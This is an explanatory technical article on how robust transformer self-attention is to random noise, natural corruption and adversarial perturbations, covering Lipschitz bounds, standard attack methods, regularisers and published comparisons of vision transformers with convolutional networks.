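# The robustness of self-attention to noise and adversarial inputs, and the regularisation methods meant to improve it

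## What is self-attention, and what does robustness mean for it?

Self-attention is an operation in which every part of an input draws information from every other part. It is the central component of the transformer, a neural-network design. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and engineers now use it for language models, image classifiers and much else. A transformer works on tokens, which are units of input such as word pieces or small image patches. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). A vision transformer, or ViT, is a transformer that classifies an image cut into patches.

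Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when something alters its input. Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues (2024), in *PIDformer*, are among the researchers who think self-attention is not very robust. They cite evidence that both deliberate attacks and ordinary noise or blur degrade the performance of vision transformers, and they attribute part of the problem to the attention operation itself. Whether they are right depends largely on the kind of alteration and how robustness is measured.

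### How a token gathers information

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key (it multiplies the entries pairwise and adds the results) and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The result is a score. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that sum to one. The token's output is the average of all the value vectors under these weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation reads:

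Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the vectors' entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are close to zero, which hampers learning.

In a worked example with three tokens and d = 4, suppose the first token's query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The three keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), so the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 60, the first token's output is about 16.9.

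A disturbance can change that output through the values or through the weights. Raising the third value from 60 to 61 moves the output by only 0.09, because the third token has little weight. Changing one entry of the third key from −1 to 1 has a much larger effect. The third score rises from 0 to 1, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the output rises to 22.7, although no value has changed. In a real layer, a token's key and value change together because both are computed from the same vector.

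The layer repeats this calculation for every token, and the weights of all tokens form the attention map. Transformers run several such calculations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original design) and combine their outputs.

Each transformer block also has residual connections, layer normalisation and a feed-forward layer. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the earlier signal carries forward. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. The feed-forward layer, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. The rest of the network may therefore amplify or reduce the effect of a weakness in the attention formula, so the formula alone does not determine how a trained model behaves.

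### Four kinds of input change

Random noise shifts each number in the input by an independent random amount, without regard to the model. Natural corruption is the damage that cameras, weather, file compression and typists cause. The usual test for it in vision is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built this test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 corruption types at five severities to ImageNet photographs. Gaussian noise is one of the 15, so noise and corruption overlap in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over such damage.

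An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to cause an error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition. If a model classifies an input x correctly, an altered input z is an adversarial example when it lies within a distance ε of x, is still a valid input, and receives a different class. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers mostly measure the distance as the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞) or as Euclidean length (ℓ2). Under ℓ∞, a budget of 4/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel value at once by up to four of the 255 brightness steps.

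Neither distance measures the replacement of whole tokens or patches well. Swapping a word or covering a patch changes a few tokens completely and leaves the others alone, so it is more natural to limit the number of tokens replaced. In text, the attacker also can't make arbitrarily small changes, because each replacement must come from a finite vocabulary. Replacement can be accidental, as when an object hides part of a scene, or adversarial.

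Good results on one of these are weak evidence about the others, mainly for a geometric reason. Suppose that a model adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.01 can change the total by 100 by moving every input in the direction of its weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so the total typically changes by only about 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this kind of calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to argue that near-linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to explain adversarial examples.

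*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the calculation to nonlinear classifiers. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the classification, where d is the number of input dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) gives the same scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. Most of this protection disappears if an attacker can choose the perturbation, even within a small random subspace. In the linear case of Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker who can search a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum.

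Experiments mostly support treating robustness to common perturbations and robustness to adversarial attacks as separate. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, on ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, rotation and squares that hid 5 to 15% of the image. They scored robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on unaltered ones. The training raised the mean score on common perturbations from 0.85 to 0.97, but the score under a strong attack with full access to the model rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Training on attacked images raised the score under attack to 0.42 but left the mean on common perturbations at 0.85.

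The paper concludes that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but its figures support this only on average, because gains on some corruptions offset losses on others. The attack-trained model did better on Gaussian noise (0.95 against 0.81) and blur (0.94 against 0.78), but worse on loss of contrast (0.75 against 0.87) and translation (0.81 against 0.89).

Newer models that contain attention show a similar gap. In *REVAL* (2025), an evaluation of large vision-language models, all the models tested held up well under image corruption. However, adversarial images made with a different model reduced InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B's accuracy by 41.1%, and typographic attacks, which place misleading text in the picture, reduced GLM-4V-9B's by 30%. But most robustness research in vision has concerned attacks, and relatively little has examined how common corruptions affect vision transformers,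 according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026).

### Searching for errors

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on attacked inputs. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then turns 500 of those 800 into errors, clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 30%.

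Measured robust accuracy depends on how well the attack searches for errors. A successful attack proves that an error exists within the budget, but an attack can also miss errors, so a failed attack proves very little and the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Four search methods recur throughout the literature.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input to find the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the loss. It then shifts every value by the full budget in that direction, in a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is quick but was not meant to find the smallest harmful change.

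Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the input back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step exceeds the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better.

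SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) needs no gradient from the model. It nudges all pixel values at once in a random pattern, then in the opposite pattern, and estimates the slope from the difference between the two results. After averaging many estimates, it takes a step and brings the perturbation back within the budget, as PGD does. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA to attack defences that looked strong, and the accuracy of one ImageNet defence fell from 75% to 0%. Defences often look stronger than they are because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead the search but inputs that cause errors still exist.

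AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that use different loss functions and halve the step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. It later became the standard evaluation for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered over 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

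### Sensitivity and the safe radius

Attacks are used to find individual errors, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move when the input moves a little. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change. For f(x) = 3x it is 3 everywhere. For f(x) = x² it depends on the region: 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 20 between x = 9 and x = 10. These are local Lipschitz constants. A global constant must hold for all x, and x² has none because its slope grows without limit. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, recall from earlier work that dot-product self-attention has no global constant either. Its scores, like x², multiply the input by itself.

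For a function with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The Jacobian's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, the function that maps (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁, 0.5x₂) has a Jacobian with 3 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the spectral norm is 3. The local Lipschitz constant in a ball around an input is the largest spectral norm the Jacobian reaches in that ball.

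For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on the constant of the whole chain. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, though the chain's true constant may be far smaller.

A Lipschitz constant says something about errors only in combination with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose that a model's vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L, in Euclidean length, around some input. A perturbation of length r can then change the gap between two scores by at most √2 × L × r; the factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

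r < margin / (√2 × L)

provided that L holds throughout the ball of that radius. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the safe radius is 0.14. Multiplying all class scores by ten would raise the margin tenfold and L tenfold and leave the radius where it was, so neither a large margin nor a small Lipschitz constant means much by itself.

The guarantee also covers only changes within the radius; beyond it, the answer may or may not change. The radius is often much smaller than the changes attackers are allowed to make. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a shift of 4/255 in each has a Euclidean length of about 6.1. To rule out errors at that length with a margin of 2, L would have to be below roughly 0.23.

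### Regularisers and changes of architecture

A regulariser is a term or procedure in training that favours some solutions over others, in this case less sensitive ones. The simplest kind adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss then becomes the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the balance between the two. JaSMin, the regulariser of Yudin and colleagues, penalises the sensitivity of the softmax in each attention head and so limits the local Lipschitz constant.

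Adversarial training, which means training on inputs attacked anew at each step, also acts through the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as an inner search for the perturbation that raises the loss most, nested within an outer search for the model parameters that minimise this worst-case loss. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the inner search has an exact solution. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the attack reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This resembles a penalty on large weights, but unlike an ordinary weight penalty, its effect can fade once the model's margins are large enough.

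The original transformer used dropout, a regularisation method that switches off a random share of the network's internal signals during training (10% in the base model) to prevent overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues found that generic regularisation methods such as dropout do not make a model significantly less vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Changing the architecture changes how self-attention is calculated. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, add a feedback term built from the difference between a scaled copy of the first layer's values and the current layer's values. They call this difference a "regularizer", although it is part of the layer and not the loss. A loss penalty is used only during training, so the finished network has the same form and takes the same computation to run as it would without the penalty. A feedback term remains active after training and acts on every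 input, including adversarial ones. Because it also changes the gradients that an attacker follows, a fair test has to attack the modified model as a whole.

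## How strongly can a self-attention layer react to a small change in its input?

There is no limit to how strongly dot-product attention can react to a small change in its input if its tokens can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* for all the usual measures of distance and any number of heads, as long as none of the weight matrices is zero. Layer normalisation limits the size of tokens in trained transformers, so the sensitivity of these models depends on how strongly attention can react within those limits and on how the attention weights are distributed.

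### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The proof looks at how fast one token's output changes when that same token moves. In the simplest case every token is a single number, and token i gives token j a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). The derivative of token i's output with respect to xᵢ is then

Pᵢᵢ + Var + Pᵢᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

where Pᵢᵢ is the weight the token gives itself, mᵢ is its output (the weighted average of all tokens), and Var is the variance of the tokens under its weights. The first term comes from the change in the token's value, the variance from the change in its query, and the last term from the change in its key.

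When xᵢ is zero, the last term vanishes and all of the token's scores are zero. With N tokens, every weight is then 1/N, and the derivative is 1/N plus the ordinary variance of the tokens. That variance grows without limit as the other tokens move further apart, so no finite constant bounds the derivative for all inputs.

With the three tokens 0, R and −R, the variance is 2R²/3 and the derivative at the first token is (2R² + 1)/3, which is about 6.3 at R = 3 and 67 at R = 10. Kim and colleagues apply the same steps to vector tokens and show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not remove the problem. When they searched numerically for inputs with the largest Jacobian norm, the norm diverged.

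However, the output is this steep only in a small region. At R = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 0.67, as the derivative predicts. Moving it to 0.1 gives 5.8 rather than the predicted 6.7, and moving it to 0.5 gives 9.9. By then almost all the weight is on the token at 10, so moving the first token further has little effect. An attention output is a weighted average of the values, so it can't leave the range they span. But because there is no global Lipschitz constant, a very small change in the input can move the output across that range.

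### Replacing the dot product with a distance

Kim and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that a token at zero has the same score with every other token, wherever the others are. Their alternative, L2 attention, scores a pair of tokens by the distance between query and key:

weight of token j for token i ∝ exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d)

In the one-number example, L2 attention uses weights proportional to exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²), and its derivative at the first token is about 1.4 at R = 1 and very close to 1 at R = 3 and R = 10. The derivative stays near 1 at the larger values because a distant token's weight shrinks much faster than its distance grows. At R = 1, though, L2 attention is more sensitive than dot-product attention, whose derivative there is exactly 1. This is consistent with the guarantee for L2 attention, which covers only the worst case over all inputs.

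The guarantee also requires queries and keys to use the same weight matrix. Kim and colleagues show that L2 attention with arbitrary, separate matrices has no global Lipschitz constant either. Their proof also requires multiplying each head's output by an extra matrix built from the query weights, which they expect to do little harm.

With these changes, the Lipschitz constant for N tokens grows at most like log N when distance is measured by the largest change in any entry, and at most like √N log N for Euclidean distance. The term that grows like log N is about 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 6.4 for 10,000. The bound also contains the norms of the weight matrices, so large learned weights can still make it large. To check the log N bound, Kim and colleagues searched for inputs at which the layer's output changes fastest, using 100 to 1,000 tokens that were each a single number. The highest rate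 of change they found stayed below the bound but grew with N at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the bound has the right growth rate but that its constant factor may be larger than necessary.

Kim and colleagues measured how these changes affected character-level language modelling on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. Replacing the dot product with the L2 distance hardly changed the test loss, and sharing the query and key matrix raised it slightly. Dividing the layer by its bound, which forces the Lipschitz constant below 1, made shallow models clearly worse. With two layers and a fixed learning rate, the loss was 1.246, compared with 1.061 for dot-product attention. Adding layers closed most of this gap, and the best losses at any depth were 1.029 for the bounded model and 1.017 for dot-product attention. At a fixed learning rate, dot-product models failed to train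 beyond ten layers, whereas both L2 versions trained stably with 18. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether L2 attention makes fewer errors on noisy or attacked text.

### Bounded inputs and longer sequences

Layer normalisation rules out the inputs on which the proof depends. It puts every token vector on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on learned parameters. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that attention receives normalised tokens whether a transformer normalises before or after each attention layer. Once training has fixed these parameters, all tokens lie within some fixed radius R of the origin. Dot-product attention has a Lipschitz constant on such a region, as every continuously differentiable function does. Kim and colleagues warn that this alone helps little, because the constant may be very large.

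Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, derived an explicit bound on how strongly self-attention can react to a small change when its inputs lie in a bounded region. They treat a sequence as a distribution of points and measure the distance between two sequences by how far one distribution must be moved to match the other. They can therefore compare sequences of different lengths, such as a sentence before and after a word is deleted. The bound is proportional to the region's diameter and to the steepness of the exponentiated score, and inversely proportional to the smallest value of the exponentiated score.

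The division makes the bound very large. If each token is a single number between −3 and 3 and only the query changes, the derivative is a variance of numbers in that range, so it can't exceed 9. The formula gives a bound of about 2.4 billion. Vuckovic and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be large in practice. They argue that the method is not obviously wasteful, because dot-product attention has no finite constant without a limit on token size.

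Vuckovic and colleagues also point out that smoothness can be a fault. Earlier research found that language models often complete "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with the same word, "dog". Vuckovic and colleagues suggest that inserting "not" moves the model's internal vectors too little for the final layer to tell the sentences apart, but they did not test this hypothesis.

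Castin and colleagues obtained a much smaller bound for a fixed number of tokens n. They write the score of two tokens as a product of the two vectors with a single matrix A, which combines the query and key weights and the division by √d. If V is the value matrix and all tokens lie within radius R, the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. The bound grows like √n as the sequence gets longer.

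The √n comes from the worst case, in which one token sits apart from the others and each of the others puts almost all of its attention weight on it. If that token moves by a small distance δ, n − 1 outputs each move by about δ, so the combined change has a Euclidean length of about δ√(n − 1). At the other extreme, when all tokens are identical and V leaves vectors unchanged, the Jacobian has spectral norm 1 for any n.

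Castin and colleagues call the bound tight in how it grows with n, but its value can still be far above the true constant. Their lower bound depends on R²γ, where γ is a factor derived from the eigenvalues of A. This product was on the order of 100 to 1,000 in the trained text models they measured. If it is 100 and the input has 197 tokens, with the same simple V, the constant is at least 14, but the upper bound is at least 4,900. Yudin and colleagues later improved the upper bound's constant factor, which lowers the 4,900 to about 2,800.

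Castin and colleagues then measured the Jacobian's spectral norm on real text. They ran passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles through the language models BERT and GPT-2, and recorded the input vectors of particular attention layers. In pretrained BERT and in GPT-2 with random weights, the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), so quadrupling the length of a passage raised it by about 40%. Growth like √n would have doubled it. When they replaced the recorded vectors with artificial ones modelled on the worst case, the norm did grow like √n. For BERT, these vectors were about as large as real ones. For the untrained GPT-2, they had to be larger, with a radius of 100 against 27.7 for real text.

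In pretrained GPT-2, the norm could grow faster than √n on real text. This does not contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed R, because GPT-2's learned position information made the average token size vary with passage length, even after normalisation. The slower growth in BERT therefore does not hold for all trained language models.

The dependence on length also comes partly from the choice of distance. Euclidean distance adds up the changes in all tokens, so many small changes count as a large one. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) instead measures the largest change in any one token. Under that measure, a rescaled form of attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when its queries, keys and values have unit size. For larger inputs, the bound depends on their size but not on their number. Both measures are valid. An attacker who can slightly alter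 every patch of an image can make a larger Euclidean change when there are more patches, whereas an attacker who can replace only one word can't make a larger change just because the text is longer.

Later research has refined these bounds, but they still require a limit on token size. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still describes dot-product attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz, with bounds that increase with sequence length and input size.

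### How the attention weights affect the bound

The bounds above use only the size of the tokens and the weight matrices, so they are the same for a token that attends to one neighbour and a token that attends to everything. Yudin and colleagues derived a bound that separates these cases. For a head with attention map P and tokens stacked in a matrix X, the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most

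‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · s)

The first term covers changes in the values with the attention weights held fixed. The second covers changes in the attention weights. Here s is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian over the rows of P, so it measures how strongly a small change in the scores can alter the weights of the most sensitive token.

If x₁ and x₂ are a token's two largest weights, its softmax Jacobian has a spectral norm of at most

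g₁ = x₁(1 − x₁ + x₂)

For weights of 0.5 and 0.5, g₁ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, its highest possible value. For weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. For uniform weights over N tokens, it is 1/N, or about 0.005 with 196 tokens. In these three cases g₁ equals the exact norm, but it is usually slightly higher. For example, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a g₁ of 0.38, while the exact norm is 0.37.

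A token is therefore most sensitive when it divides its attention between two tokens with equal scores, because a small change in the scores can shift much of the weight from one to the other. If one score is far higher, the same change has little effect. Under uniform attention, each weight is so small that a small change in the scores can't move much of the total. The maximum of 0.5 also means that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, although several earlier analyses used 1. Yudin and colleagues built their JaSMin penalty from g₁.

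On ViT-L, a large vision transformer, g₁ overestimated the exact norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier formula Yudin and colleagues tested. Their bound for the whole attention operation was also lower than the earlier ones on average over 5,000 ImageNet images. In the one-number example with tokens at 0, 3 and −3, the full Jacobian has a spectral norm of about 6.4. Yudin and colleagues' bound gives 13, and the bound of Castin and colleagues gives 56. The comparison is not quite fair, because the bound of 56 holds for every set of three tokens in that range, while 13 holds only for this set.

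For long sequences, the weight-dependent bound can be looser than one that grows like √n. ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to the number of tokens n, and unless s shrinks at the same time, the bound then grows linearly with n.

Concentrated attention makes s small, but it can still leave a layer sensitive to some input changes, because ‖P‖ depends on which tokens receive the attention. ‖P‖ is only 1 if each token attends to a different one, but it reaches √N if all N tokens attend to the same one, because every output then copies any change in that token.

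### What attention does to random noise

Averaging also reduces noise. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, state how much for image generators that work by removing noise step by step. Suppose that every token carries independent noise of variance σ² and that the attention weights w₁ to w_N stay fixed. Independent variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight, so the noise in the weighted average has variance

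σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

The sum of squares ranges from 1/N, when the weights are uniform, to 1, when a single token has all the weight. The table lists it alongside g₁ for several distributions.

| Attention weights | Sensitivity of the weights (g₁) | Share of noise variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.815 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform over 3 tokens | 0.33 | 0.33 |
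| Uniform over 196 tokens | 0.005 | 0.005 |

When attention is concentrated on one token, the weights are stable but nearly all the noise gets through. Splitting attention evenly between two tokens halves the noise variance but makes the weights as sensitive as possible to small changes. Uniform attention over many tokens reduces the noise and keeps the weights stable, but it gives every token the same average and so no longer selects anything. Yudin and colleagues connect this extreme to rank collapse, the tendency of token vectors to become alike as attention layers are stacked.

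Real noise also enters the queries and keys, so it changes the attention weights. Suppose the tokens are 0, 10 and −10, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first token's weights are uniform, so the formula predicts noise of about 0.06 in its output. But shifting the first token alone by 0.1 changes the weights enough to move its output by 5.8, about a hundred times as much. The formula is reliable only where the scores barely respond to the noise. It also assumes independent noise, which is most plausible at the first layer because attention mixes the noise of different tokens before it reaches later layers.

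### From a bound to a trained model

An upper bound can prove that a layer is stable, but a large bound is not evidence that the layer is fragile. The true constant may be much smaller, as the figures of 9 and 2.4 billion illustrate. Stacking layers widens the gap between the bound and the true constant. An attention layer with constant L has a constant of at most 1 + L once its residual connection is included. Twelve such layers with L = 14 have a combined bound of 15¹², about 130 trillion, before counting the feed-forward layers. A change to a real input would be amplified by close to that much only if it were near the worst case at every layer, and in matching directions. Proofs of robustness for whole models have to avoid this growth in the bound.

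A large Jacobian norm measured at a real input is better evidence, because it means that some small change to the layer's input would strongly alter its output. That change may still be harmless. It is a change to internal vectors, and there may be no permitted change to the pixels or words that would produce it. Later layers may shrink its effect, or the margin between the classes may be wide enough that the prediction stays the same. The norm also measures the layer's sensitivity only in its most sensitive direction, which an attacker can target but random noise mostly misses.

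The lack of a global Lipschitz constant is even weaker evidence. It arises because tokens can lie arbitrarily far apart, which layer normalisation prevents. Networks that have a global constant can also be vulnerable. Convolutional networks have one because they consist of linear maps and simple nonlinear functions with known constants, yet the conventionally trained ResNet-18 that Laugros and colleagues tested had virtually no robustness to a strong attack.

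## Are trained vision transformers more brittle than convolutional networks?

Conventionally trained vision transformers are not generally more brittle than convolutional networks. In close comparisons from 2021 and 2022, small adversarial changes to every pixel broke both, though transformers usually held up better when the results differed. Transformers also tended to do better on noise, blur and other natural corruptions if they had enough training data or strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The best evidence that transformers are more brittle comes from attacks that concentrate on a few patches, because attention can spread the effect of one altered token to all the others.

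These comparisons are several years old and cover image classifiers of that period. Most of the convolutional networks in them are ResNets, which apply small filters across the image.

### Small changes to every pixel

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers of 86 to 632 million parameters with ResNets of 23 to 965 million. The models came in three versions, pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or JFT-300M (about 300 million), and all were then trained further on ImageNet-1k. The attack used eight steps of PGD on 1,000 images, with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for two pairs of models. In the model names, B and L stand for base and large, and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

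| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101x1 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 14.3 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | 10.3 | 10.5 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| JFT-300M | 5.4 | 8.1 | 19.7 | 19.5 |

The transformers were clearly more robust than the ResNets with the smallest dataset. With more data, their lead shrank or disappeared, partly because the ResNets improved. ViT-B/16 became less robust with each larger dataset. It is also harder to compare with ResNet-101x1 because it has 86 million parameters and ResNet-101x1 has 45 million.

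The choice of attack also mattered. Among the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the ResNets withstood the one-step FGSM attack better in all four pairs tested, but the transformers withstood PGD better in three of the four. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect that the transformer's first layer, which processes each patch as a whole, gives FGSM a gradient coordinated over a larger region. This matters less for PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step.

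Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found a much larger advantage for transformers. They ran AutoAttack on publicly released models, allowing it to change each pixel value by at most 0.001 of the brightness range, about a quarter of one brightness step. ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy and a ResNet-50 variant kept 13.2%. However, the transformer had about twice as many parameters and had been pretrained on 14 million images, while the ResNet had no pretraining on a larger dataset.

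Pretraining data alone does not explain the gap. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images reached only 8.1%, while a small DeiT model with no extra images reached 43.1%. Self-attention doesn't guarantee the advantage either. Swin-S, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, scored 7.9%, below the plain ResNet. Under 40-step PGD, a weaker attack, Swin-S scored higher than the ResNet, 40.0% to 28.2%.

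Shao and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to relying less on high-frequency patterns, meaning fine detail such as edges and lines. To test this, they made PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.01 and filtered out either the coarse or the fine part of each perturbation. With only the fine part left, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet-50 variant 3.3%. With only the coarse part, ViT-B/16 scored 55.8% and the ResNet-50 variant 59.0%, so the transformer was more robust only to the fine part. However, because they filtered the perturbations after the attack, these were not the most harmful perturbations possible in either range.

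The advantage also disappears quickly as the budget grows. At 0.003, ViT-S/16 fell to 6.0%, and at 0.01 every model was at or close to zero.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) used still larger budgets, about 8/255 on CIFAR-10's small images and 16/255 on ImageNet. It tested transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are enlarged ResNets with the same kind of large-scale pretraining as ViT. Each attack started from 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly. Two strong attacks, one of them a component of AutoAttack, reduced every model's accuracy to 0%. Under FGSM on ImageNet, however, accuracy was 60.9% for the largest BiT model, 27.9% for ViT-L/16 and 11.8% for ResNet-50.

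Mahmood and colleagues conclude that vision transformers offer no additional security against an attacker with full access to the model. Their experiment supports that conclusion but can't rank the two families, because all the models scored zero. The families can both score zero and still have different weaknesses. Adversarial images made with a BiT version of ResNet-50 caused errors in ViT-L/16 less than 16% of the time on each of three datasets, while images made with ViT-L/16 caused errors in the BiT model 34 to 48% of the time.

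### Matching the training recipe

The early comparisons did not separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Bai, Mei and colleagues criticised this in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) and compared two models of similar size, DeiT-S with 22 million parameters and ResNet-50 with 25 million. Both trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-1k alone, and reached clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, accuracy was 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At 4/255, it was 0.0% for both.

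The 35-point gap that Shao and colleagues found shrinks to about four points when data, size and training length are similar. Even these four points may not come from attention, because DeiT-S still used a different optimiser from ResNet-50, as well as strong data augmentation that ResNet-50 did not use. After adversarial training, both models scored 35.5% at a perturbation size of 4/255 once ResNet-50 had the transformer's activation function, the simple nonlinear function between its layers.

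DeiT illustrates how much the training recipe matters. The version Shao and colleagues tested scored 43.1%, while the one Bai and colleagues tested scored 22.1% at the same budget. The architectures are nearly identical, but the first model learned partly by imitating another network (distillation), and the public DeiT recipe trains for 300 epochs by default. The two studies also used different numbers of test images, but the gap between their DeiT scores is about five times the gap between the matched transformer and ResNet.

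Shao and colleagues defend comparing separately tuned models because a common training recipe could favour one architecture. Bai and colleagues' experiments give this some support: switching ResNet-50 to the transformer's optimiser lowered its clean accuracy by one percentage point and made it slightly worse on corrupted images. A matched recipe is still better for isolating the effect of the architecture. Comparing released models is more useful to someone choosing between them, but it can't show that self-attention caused the result.

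### Natural corruptions

Transformers have a more consistent advantage on natural corruptions. The usual measure is mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, which is a model's error rate, averaged over corruption types and severities, relative to that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Lower values are better. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared ViT and BiT models, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Bai and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet-1k alone. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) tested redesigned ResNets without attention.

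| Comparison | Transformer and its corruption error | Convolutional network and its corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Chen | ViT-L/16: 45.5 | BiT-M R101x3: 58.3 |
| Bai and colleagues, usual recipe for each model | DeiT-S: 48.0 | ResNet-50: 57.9 |
| Bai and colleagues, best recipe found for ResNet-50 | DeiT-S: 48.0 | ResNet-50: 52.3 |
| Bai and colleagues, 300 epochs and a larger ResNet | DeiT-S: 42.8 | ResNet-101: 45.8 |
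| *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* | DeiT-S: 42.8 | Robust-ResNet-DW: 41.7 |

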